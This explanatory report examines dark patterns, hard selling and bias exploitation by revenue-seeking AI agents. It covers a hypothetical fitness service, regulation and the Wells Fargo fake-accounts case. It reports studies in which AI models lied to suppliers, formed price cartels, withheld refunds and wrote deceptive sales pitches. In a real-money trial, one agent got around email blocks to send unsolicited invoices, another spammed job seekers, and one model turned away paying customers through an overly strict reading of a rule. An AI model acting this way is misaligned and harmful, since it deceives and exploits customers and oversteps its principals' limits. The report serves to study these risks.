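# Dark patterns, hard selling and the exploitation of customer biases by AI agents that seek profit

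## What can happen when an AI agent is told to raise revenue

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself. Companies use AI agents to answer customers, write and test web pages, set offers and send messages. An agent's principal is the person or firm that gives it its goal and on whose behalf it acts. Its mandate is the goal and any limits on it, and can be as short as "raise revenue".

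An instruction to raise revenue doesn't specify how. A firm can earn more by making its product better or cheaper, or by using tactics that work because customers forget, misjudge or give up. Many of those tactics are dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices against their own interests or intentions. Others are hard selling, which is sales pressure through urgency, persistence, guilt or emotion, whether in person, by phone or in a chat. An AI agent can do both at once, since the same system may write the web page and talk to the customer.

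### One firm and four tactics

A hypothetical online fitness service has 100,000 subscribers. Each pays $48 a month, made up of a $40 subscription and a compulsory $8 platform fee, so the service takes in $4.8 million a month. In a typical month, 50,000 people visit the site, 5,000 of them sign up, and 5,000 existing subscribers ask to cancel, so revenue stays flat. The owner tells an AI agent to raise revenue, and the agent makes four proposals.

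| Tactic | What the agent would do | Where the extra money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Advertise $40 and add the $8 on the last screen | More visitors sign up; every extra 500 bring in $24,000 a month |
| B | Replace the cancel button with a long chat | 2,000 of the 5,000 who ask to cancel give up, and each pays for three more months |
| C | Show a countdown timer that restarts for every visitor | Visitors buy before they compare or think it over |
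| D | Push paid extras at the customers who already overspend | A small group spends more |

Tactic B has the most certain return. Each month's cancellation requests bring in $288,000, from 2,000 people paying $48 a month for three months. On a revenue report, that money looks the same as payments from people who wanted to stay.

### Persuasion, lies, nudges and manipulation

Selling always involves influence, and most of it is harmless. Honest persuasion gives the customer a true reason that is relevant to the choice. If a fitness service tells visitors that it runs live classes at six in the morning, early risers have a reason to buy, and that reason still holds if they wait a day to decide. A lie makes the customer believe something false, such as that an offer has a deadline when it doesn't.

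Manipulation bypasses the customer's judgement and need not involve a false statement. *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026) locates it in the structure of the screen, where prices can be accurate and disclosures present while the flow still leads most people to the outcome that suits the operator. A rough check is whether the tactic would survive being explained to the customer, which "We made cancelling slow so that you would give up" would not. The categories overlap in practice. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) points out that some dark patterns deceive people and others manipulate them, and that they can do so openly or covertly. The timer in tactic C deceives customers through its design.

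The hardest distinction to draw is between manipulation and a nudge. A nudge changes how someone presents a set of options, without removing any, to help the person choosing. For example, countries that presume consent to organ donation have far higher consent rates than countries that ask people to opt in, because most people leave the default alone. A shop that ticks the "annual plan" box in advance relies on the same habit for its own benefit. Whether a design is manipulative therefore depends less on the technique than on whose interests it serves and whether the chooser would agree with it on reflection. An email that warns subscribers a week before renewal is a nudge, and it would cost the fitness service money.

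*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes dark patterns as design choices that subvert, impair or distort a user's ability to make free and informed choices, regardless of what the designer intended. By that definition, an AI agent told to raise revenue can produce a dark pattern even if nobody at the firm meant to trick anyone.

### The mistakes these tactics rely on

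A customer bias is a predictable error in how people choose. Because the error is predictable, a seller can build a business on it. Six such biases account for most of what tactics A to D would earn.

Tactic A relies on anchoring, the habit of judging later figures by the first one. In one experiment, participants wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then named the most they would pay for a bottle of wine. The amounts varied about threefold depending on the digits. The anchor in the fitness service's advertisement is $40, which makes the last $8 look minor.

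Tactic B relies on two biases. Fatigue makes people settle for whatever ends the effort, so some leave the chat before it reaches the cancellation. Inattention and forgetting then delay a second attempt. A customer who means to try again at the weekend forgets, overlooks the charge because it is one line on a bank statement, and is still paying three months later.

The timer in tactic C exploits loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. It makes a price that is always available seem like something the visitor is about to lose.

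Tactic D exploits present bias, the tendency to give more weight to what comes now than to what comes later. It can work here because the customer gets the extra training plan tonight but isn't billed until the end of the month. The agent's sales message could also exploit people's tendency to follow others, by telling the customer that most members at the same level have already bought the plan.

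These biases may not explain what any one customer does. A person who abandons a cancellation chat may have been busy, and a big spender may like the extras. The biases describe tendencies across thousands of customers, and a seller with thousands of sales can profit from those tendencies.

### From a list of tricks to a shared vocabulary

These practices are older than AI and the web. Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns*, trace them to three earlier trends: deceptive retailing, research on nudges, and "growth hacking", the start-up practice of designing a product so that its user base grows quickly. Growth hackers contributed the key tool, the A/B test, in which a firm shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and keeps the one that performs better. With such a test, a firm can find how many minutes a fake timer should show to hurry people without putting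 them off.

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience researcher, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and began a public list of named tricks on a website, darkpatterns.org. By 2018 the list had twelve. The site has since been renamed Deceptive Patterns on the advice of a policy lab at the World Wide Web Foundation, but the older term is still used in law and research.

Rijo describes a 2019 study in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago crawled about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 of them. They also identified 22 outside suppliers that sold the techniques ready-made. A 2022 European Commission study found a much higher rate, with at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular among EU consumers. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the crawl covered product pages on shopping sites,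 while the Commission's count covered popular services of all kinds and included common practices such as nagging and preselected options.

As lists multiplied, so did names for the same trick. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) found no single consistent definition in the literature, only a family of related concerns. Gray and colleagues tried to bring order by merging 262 entries from eleven academic, regulatory and practitioner lists. They arrived at 25 general approaches and 35 specific techniques, under five high-level strategies:

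- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays important information. Drip pricing, which is tactic A, is an example.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. Designers know one version as the "roach motel", easy to enter and difficult to leave, and tactic B would build one.
- Interface interference favours some options over others on the screen, for instance with a large bright "accept" button beside a refusal in small grey type.
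- Forced action demands an extra step before people can go on, such as opening an account in order to look at a price.
- Social engineering works on biases and social norms. A countdown clock that resets itself, as in tactic C, belongs here.

Tactic D fits the scheme badly. Gray and colleagues include personalisation, but they define it as using personal data to manipulate a person's goals while hiding the alternatives. An agent could push extras at overspenders while showing a clear price and an easy way to decline. Any harm would then come from the choice of target, which someone inspecting the screen would miss.

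### Legal but harmful

A tactic is "legal but harmful" if it leaves customers worse off without breaking any clear rule. Commercial practices fall roughly into three groups.

Some of these tactics are clearly banned. Most of the banned ones involve a false statement of fact, which consumer law in the United States and Europe has long prohibited in selling. Tactic C is one of them, because its timer shows a deadline that does not exist. The US Federal Trade Commission lists countdown clocks that reset among its examples of dark patterns. A ban does not guarantee prosecution, and US authorities rarely pursue false "closing down" sales, which are also unlawful.

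Other tactics are contested because no rule names them, and their legality depends on how a regulator or court applies a broad standard. American law prohibits "unfair" practices, which regulators identify by weighing the injury to customers against the practice's benefits and considering whether customers could have avoided the injury. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially distort their decisions. Rijo counts at least six EU legal instruments that bear on dark patterns, but no federal statute in the United States dedicated to them. Gray and colleagues observed in 2024 that enforcement and case law had not yet established which practices these broad prohibitions make illegal. With tactic B, for example, a firm may ask a departing customer a question or two, but few laws specify when the questions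 become an obstacle. The legality of tactic A varies by country and product.

The third group is lawful. It includes pricing at $39.99 instead of $40, which is common although it works by making people remember a lower price. Tactic D, as the agent proposes it, also falls mostly in this group, because it offers adults a real product at its real price.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026 and not yet law, would move much of the contested group into the banned one. It would prohibit deceptive and manipulative interfaces for every trader with an online interface, and blacklist designs that are unfair in all circumstances. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) lists false claims that a product has almost sold out among the targets. Tactic D might be largely unaffected. According to EU Internet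 Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising omits it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether the text protects consumers well where AI agents are concerned.

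An AI agent that searches for whatever sells will tend to settle on contested tactics, those that are neither clearly banned nor clearly harmless. Its training and its principal's instructions usually rule out open fraud and anything on a list of banned practices. The harmless lawful tactics are old and competitors already use them, so they offer little extra revenue. Contested tactics still raise revenue, partly because cautious firms have avoided them, and no simple filter catches them. An agent can end up using them through search alone, without any bad intent. Narayanan and colleagues make the same point about A/B testing, which can produce dark patterns by itself if the firm measures only its own gains. For example, shrinking the "Sponsored" label on an advertisement increases clicks, but the test does not record that some people thought they were clicking on something else. *Deception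 at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a related tendency in language models, which put more deceptive designs in the shop pages they wrote when the prompt stressed sales.

### Why competition may not cure it

Competition may not stop the fitness service from hiding a fee. Another firm could expose the fee to win the service's customers, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) presents a model that explains why this can fail.

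Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing and which guests don't think about when they book. Competition pushes the hotel's total revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room at $80. Suppose an honest rival offers rooms at $100 with free extras and tells everyone about the first hotel's charges. Guests still choose the first hotel, because they can book the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi. The trouble is worth perhaps $10, which brings the total to $90, still less than the rival's $100. The rival has paid to inform guests, but only the guests benefit. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Customers who understand the trap become less profitable to every firm, so no firm wants to educate them.

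The result depends on the share of customers who overlook the extras. In the model, hotels keep hiding the extras when that share exceeds the cost of avoiding them divided by their price, here $10 over $20, or one half. If the share is 60%, the room sells for $88. Unwary guests pay $108 in total, while alert guests pay $88 and go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras, which is still less than the honest hotel's $100. If the share is 40%, the room sells for $92, and alert guests would choose the honest hotel because their total would otherwise be $102.

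In this model, total industry profits are the same whether or not firms hide the charge, because competition lowers the advertised price enough to offset it. Customers who overlook the charge subsidise those who watch for it, and a single firm that stops hiding it loses business.

The main version of the model concerns extras that a careful customer can avoid, but the $8 platform fee is compulsory. Gabaix and Laibson reach a stronger result for unavoidable charges, which is that hiding the charge is the only equilibrium as long as some customers fail to take it into account. If a rival of the fitness service advertised its full price of $48, it would gain nothing from people who know about the fee, since both services cost the same in the end, and it would lose everyone who compares $48 with $40.

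Customers learn to avoid hidden charges, and consumer magazines help them. Research on banks found that people pay fewer add-on fees the longer they hold an account. Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to hide each charge and price it high at first, then lower the price as people catch on. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new ways to hide prices. An agent that can devise and test a new fee every week would let firms do this faster, and customers would still have to learn about each fee by paying it.

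## What AI agents have done when told to make money

The owner of the fitness service asked only for more revenue, and the agent responded with a fake timer and a slow cancellation chat. An agent can find such tactics by trial and error, testing many versions of a page or message and keeping whatever sells. It can also find them by planning, because the language model that drives it learned from text that describes most sales tricks. Researchers have studied trial and error mainly by training models on simulated sales. They have studied planning by giving agents a business to run and reviewing what they did.

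### How trial and error finds a manipulative tactic

An A/B test is a simple form of trial and error, and a bandit algorithm automates it. On a website, the algorithm sends most visitors to the page that has sold best so far and a few to the alternatives, which may turn out to sell better. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide coins in a similar way.

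Suppose the fitness service lets such an algorithm choose between its usual page, where 10% of visitors sign up, and a page with the restarting timer, where 11% do. The algorithm soon shows the timer to nearly all of the 50,000 monthly visitors, and the service gains close to 500 extra sign-ups a month. The algorithm records which page each visitor saw and whether the visitor paid, so nothing in its data shows that the deadline is false. The same is true of an A/B test that measures only the firm's gains.

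Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, extends the principle to sequences of actions. Such a program could learn that people who ignored two discount emails tend to buy after a third that arrives late at night. They might buy because they are tired, but the program can learn the pattern without data on its cause.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan, 2020) tested this idea on people before today's language models existed. The researchers trained a neural network to predict people's next choices in simple games. A second program, the adversary, practised against that network and then played against real people. In one game, people chose repeatedly between two options, and the adversary decided when each would pay a reward. It had to assign the same number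 of rewards to both options, yet it steered people to its preferred one about 70% of the time. It learned when to place the rewards without being programmed with a theory of human weaknesses. The stakes were small, and choosing an option in a game is very different from buying a subscription.

### Language models trained to sell

Later studies applied trial and error to language models, which can vary every word of a sales pitch. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics. Each model wrote two pitches from a product's Amazon description. Twenty customers, each played by another language model with its own personality, commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.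 Afterwards, a separate model checked 1,024 new pitches for claims the product description did not support.

Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time after training on winning pitches alone, and 55.9% of the time after training with text feedback. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with the first method and to 2.60% with the second. El and Zou report a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the first method and the deception figure from the second. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. At that rate, a service that wrote a pitch for each of its 50,000 monthly visitors would mislead about 160 more of them a month.

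The share of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after training on winning pitches, while its sales barely changed. In pitches for a sports watch case, the untrained model did not mention the material, the model trained on winning pitches wrote of "high-quality materials", and the model trained with text feedback wrote that the case was silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The instructions had told the models to stay truthful.

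The customers in the training were simulated, so El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to people. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that the sales gains carry over to people, but it doesn't show that the false claims caused the gains, because the test compared whole pitches.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied AI agents bargaining over groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The seller agent had a lowest acceptable price, the buyer agent had a highest one, and they exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. A language model that knew both limits rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness even against the agent's own interest),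 with 2 for withholding information without lying.

The agents were already misleading before any training. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' limits and the other side knew only its own. Despite their dishonesty, they got the worse deal, because the other side opened with a bold offer and they gave ground.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the possible gain from a trade. For a bag of rice that the seller would sell for as little as $1 and the buyer would buy for up to $2, a trained seller raised the price by the equivalent of 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training algorithm. Its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The buyer was a copy of the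 same small model without this training, and a person might have refused the deal.

In an example from a model trained to play both sides, the messages stayed as bland and polite as before, but the offers moved past the other side's limit. Someone reviewing only the wording of such a sales chat would have found little to object to.

Pressure can also come from a search instead of training. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to improve the emotions a buyer agent expresses while haggling. The search generated many sequences of emotions, such as anger followed by sadness, kept those that saved the most money in the fewest turns, and recombined and mutated them. In a test of different search lengths, savings rose from 11.4% of the seller's first price after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five.

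Long and colleagues also report that seller agents learned manipulative tactics through this process. One threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. But the search changed only the buyers. The sellers ran on standard models with no emotional instructions, so it is more likely that the models could already produce these tactics.

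### Planning by a model that already knows the tricks

Language models learn from text that includes sales manuals, negotiation advice and articles about dark patterns, so a model can propose a fake deadline before it has any sales data. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that prompts that stressed sales led to more deceptive shop pages. Planning often leaves evidence that trial and error doesn't, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. A system can also combine the two, for example by having a model draft twenty tactics and a bandit algorithm choose among them.

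The longest public record of agents planning for profit comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a vending machine in San Francisco. The model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model cannot pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds.

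The model's instructions are to maximise profit and include the line "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, but each is scored separately.

Models often misremember prices, so a false price may be a mistake rather than a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it as it wrote) or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule probably undercounts lies, because it misses an invented figure when the true price is no longer in the window and the model's reasoning doesn't mention the invention.

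The table gives each model's average balance over five or six runs of the single-player version. The conduct described comes from both versions. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
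| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, joined or proposed price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive practices like those of Opus 4.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
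| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price cartels, lies to suppliers, lies to customers about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices |

#### Invented supplier quotes

The most common lie in these accounts is a false price in a negotiation. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Soon afterwards it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged over several months, although it had worked with that distributor for about three weeks.

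Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler was charging $2.45. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

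#### Price cartels

Most of the cartels appeared in the Arena, where a price war costs every seller money. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and the restricted model Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Fable 5, released soon after, behaved more like the earlier models. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

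The agents also broke agreements with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices once they knew they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed splitting products between sellers or setting price floors. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

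#### Refused refunds

The agents dealt with customers most directly over refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Inc. reported this episode along with Andon Labs' finding that the model had lied to customers about refunds. Opus 5 made no false promises about refunds, but TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that it ignored complaints that deserved one. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena games. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

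In Vending-Bench, the behaviour closest to tactic B at the fitness service is ignoring a complaint about a $3.50 snack. The seller tells no lie but relies on the customer giving up, because few people will pursue a claim that small.

#### Did the lying pay?

A single lie could be profitable, as when the false quote of $1.00 cut the price of a soda by about a quarter. But the models that lied didn't consistently earn more than those that didn't. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, while GPT-6 Sol lied and came second. Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs attributes high scores mainly to steady work over the whole year and to finding good prices, through persistent negotiation or better suppliers. Comparing models can't show whether lying raises earnings, because the models also differ in ability. A fairer test would run the same model through the same year twice, once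 with lying ruled out.

Small samples also make the ranking less certain. Andon Labs reports a margin of $2,094 either way on Opus 5's average balance, far more than the model's lead over Opus 4.7. The Arena results for the three newest models come from four games.

#### Would the agents treat real customers this way?

Most of the lies that Andon Labs describes were told to suppliers. Bluffing about a rival's offer is common in wholesale bargaining, and a human buyer might do it without thinking of it as fraud. The simulated shoppers pay once for a snack and leave. Vending-Bench has no subscriptions to cancel, no checkout page on which to hide a fee and no big spenders to pursue, so it can't test whether an agent would use tactics A, B or D. It does include two harms to customers, withheld refunds and price-fixing among sellers.

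The models may also have recognised Vending-Bench as a game, in which case their false quotes may be closer to a bluff at cards. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist, told Sky News in February 2026 that models have a good grasp of their situation, including when they are being trained or tested. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) also quotes his view that released models are less likely to lie to their users, because developers give them extra training to make good behaviour stick.

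Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, rejects the idea that this makes the conduct safe. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Anthropic's own tests gave a different result. Days before Andon Labs published its results for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic used standard audit environments, while Andon Labs gave the model a profit target for a simulated year.

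### Trials with real money

Trials in real businesses remove some of the doubt about results from games. Bottleneck Labs tests agents with real accounts and real customers. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes its first trial, in which the agent had 24 hours and $350 to grow an existing iPhone app with 61 users. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue, and the trial lost $447.

The company then gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer, a bank account, an email address and an account with Stripe, a payments company. Each model had 72 hours and was told to make as much money as it could, starting immediately. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running the models cost another $2,800 or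 so.

Two of the seven agents turned to tactics that could have harmed people. Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audited software projects and emailed the owners free reports. When its email providers began to block it, it switched to Stripe, which emails invoices itself. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was a legitimate sales action because the recipients had already received a free audit. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and voided the invoices.

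Unsolicited invoices, like forgotten subscriptions, make money when people don't check what they are paying for. The agent's stated aim was only to get around the email limits, which Stripe let it do. Grok 4.5 found the same workaround and sent $81 in invoices.

Grok's main business was a résumé service, for which it collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a technology forum. It wrote to them repeatedly, and one recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. The repeated emails were a form of hard selling. The other agents spent much of their time inactive, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Each model ran only once, so the trial shows what an agent can do with an open-ended instruction but gives little evidence of how often it would do so.

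Andon Labs set stricter rules for its own trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the trial. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

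All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each and $2,742 in total, before the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra won by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable sold mostly energy reports for building permits and printed funeral programmes, and spent more on advertising than it earned.

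Faisal reports no spam or surprise invoices like those in the Bottleneck Labs trial. The ban on cold outreach is an obvious explanation, but the newer models and different business platform may also have contributed. Some dishonesty remained. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date.

All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Sellers use hidden fees and countdown timers to get more visitors to buy, but Faisal doesn't mention the agents' websites using either.

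## Setting the goal: instructions, sales targets and the Wells Fargo case

An AI agent's principal has to give it instructions before it acts. Firms gave people targets as simple as "raise revenue" long before they gave them to AI agents. The best-documented failure of such targets happened at Wells Fargo, a large American bank whose employees opened millions of accounts and products without customers' permission. The bank's rules forbade this, and its published strategy was to start with customers' needs.

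### How sales targets led to fake accounts

From 1998, Wells Fargo relied increasingly on cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. It published the average number of products per household, 6.16 at the end of 2013, and presented growth in this figure to investors as proof that the strategy worked. To keep the figure rising, the leaders of the bank's retail arm, the Community Bank, raised sales goals nearly every year. Four independent directors later investigated with an outside law firm, and the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that the retail leaders often knew the goals were out of reach. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because only half the regions could expect to meet them.

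Each branch received its goals as daily numbers. A scorecard updated daily compared employees' results with the plan, and reports called "Motivators" ranked districts against one another. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Targets rose each January for a campaign called "Jump into January", and managers encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives they could sell to. In some regions, managers called their staff several times a day to ask for the latest figures. Many employees feared losing their jobs if they fell short, and some did lose them.

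Thousands of employees met their sales targets dishonestly. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of 2020, Wells Fargo admitted that staff had forged signatures to open accounts, applied for credit cards in customers' names and created PINs to activate debit cards that customers hadn't authorised. Others talked customers into opening duplicate accounts they had no use for.

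Some employees got around the bank's checks. To discourage empty accounts, the bank gave sales credit only when a new account received a minimum deposit. Some employees then moved a customer's money into the new account without asking, or briefly deposited their own, a practice known as "simulated funding". The bank also surveyed customers, so some employees entered false phone numbers to keep the surveyors from reaching them. At one branch, this removed at least 192 customers' numbers from the records.

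Bad sales also pushed up later goals. The bank set growth targets on top of the previous year's total, which included accounts that nobody used, so staff had to open even more of them to show growth. The same could happen at the fitness service. Once tactic B was adding to revenue, an owner who asked for 5% more would be starting from a total that included money from people who had tried to leave.

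Consultants working for the bank identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that employees may have opened without permission and funded in this way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, cited that number in its 2016 order. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them branch staff.

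### Why the bank blamed individuals

In 2004, an internal investigator at Wells Fargo wrote that cases of employees manipulating sales figures had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Another manager called the problem a "growing plague". The Community Bank's leaders responded with training, detection and dismissals but kept the sales model.

By 2013, Wells Fargo was dismissing about 1% of its Community Bank workforce each year for sales violations. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this as good news because it seemed to show that the other 99% behaved properly. The bank's directors pointed out that the figure covered only the employees it had caught, and that 1% every year adds up. "Effect was confused with cause," they wrote. The bank blamed dishonest employees for the fake accounts without asking what had led so many to act dishonestly.

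Other departments missed the pattern because they handled cases one at a time. Human resources had records of the violations but no way to combine them, and the lawyers focused on individual claims. Until 2015, many of the staff responsible for controls also believed that customers had not been harmed, because they counted only fees and penalties and ignored the misuse of customers' identities.

Few employees said that senior managers had ordered them to cheat. The directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 investigation records and found only nine in which an employee accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct. Junior staff more often blamed their branch managers. One employee said everyone understood what a manager meant by remarking, late in the day, that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts. Employees seldom mentioned bonuses and usually cited pressure to meet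 the goals. That explanation was convenient for them, but the directors found other evidence that supported it.

The bank's data fit the same explanation. Quarterly allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in mid-2007 to 1,469 at the end of 2013, as the goals became harder to meet, and fell after the bank eased them. The share of new accounts that received a real deposit dropped from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. The bank also monitored its staff more closely after 2013, so easier goals may not explain all of the improvement.

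In September 2016, Wells Fargo settled with two federal regulators and the City of Los Angeles for $185 million, a total reported in 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017). That month it also announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches. The directors later cut or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. In February 2020, the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal, civil and securities investigations.

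The Federal Reserve had also limited Wells Fargo's growth in 2018. It lifted that limit in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of its enforcement action on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). No public consent orders against the bank remain, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

### What the wording of a goal does to AI models

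Chen and colleagues tested the effect of including ordinary business goals in a prompt. They had four language models write 1,080 online shop components of 15 kinds, such as deal banners and cancellation forms. Designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components. A third of the prompts included nine sales rules, such as "Maximize conversion rate" and "Minimize shopping cart abandonment". Another third included seven rules about making the page clear and easy to use.

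| Rules added to the prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Nine sales rules | 68.3% |
| Seven user-interest rules | 46.7% |

The sales rules raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points, although none of them asked for deception. The user-interest rules lowered it by 5.8 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The definition of a deceptive design was broad enough to include a bright red button meant to create urgency. Most of the extra cases under the sales rules were visual steering of this kind, so fraud didn't necessarily rise by 15.8 points. Across all the prompts, 81.9% of the membership cancellation components contained a deceptive design, and the most extreme let customers pause their membership but not cancel it.

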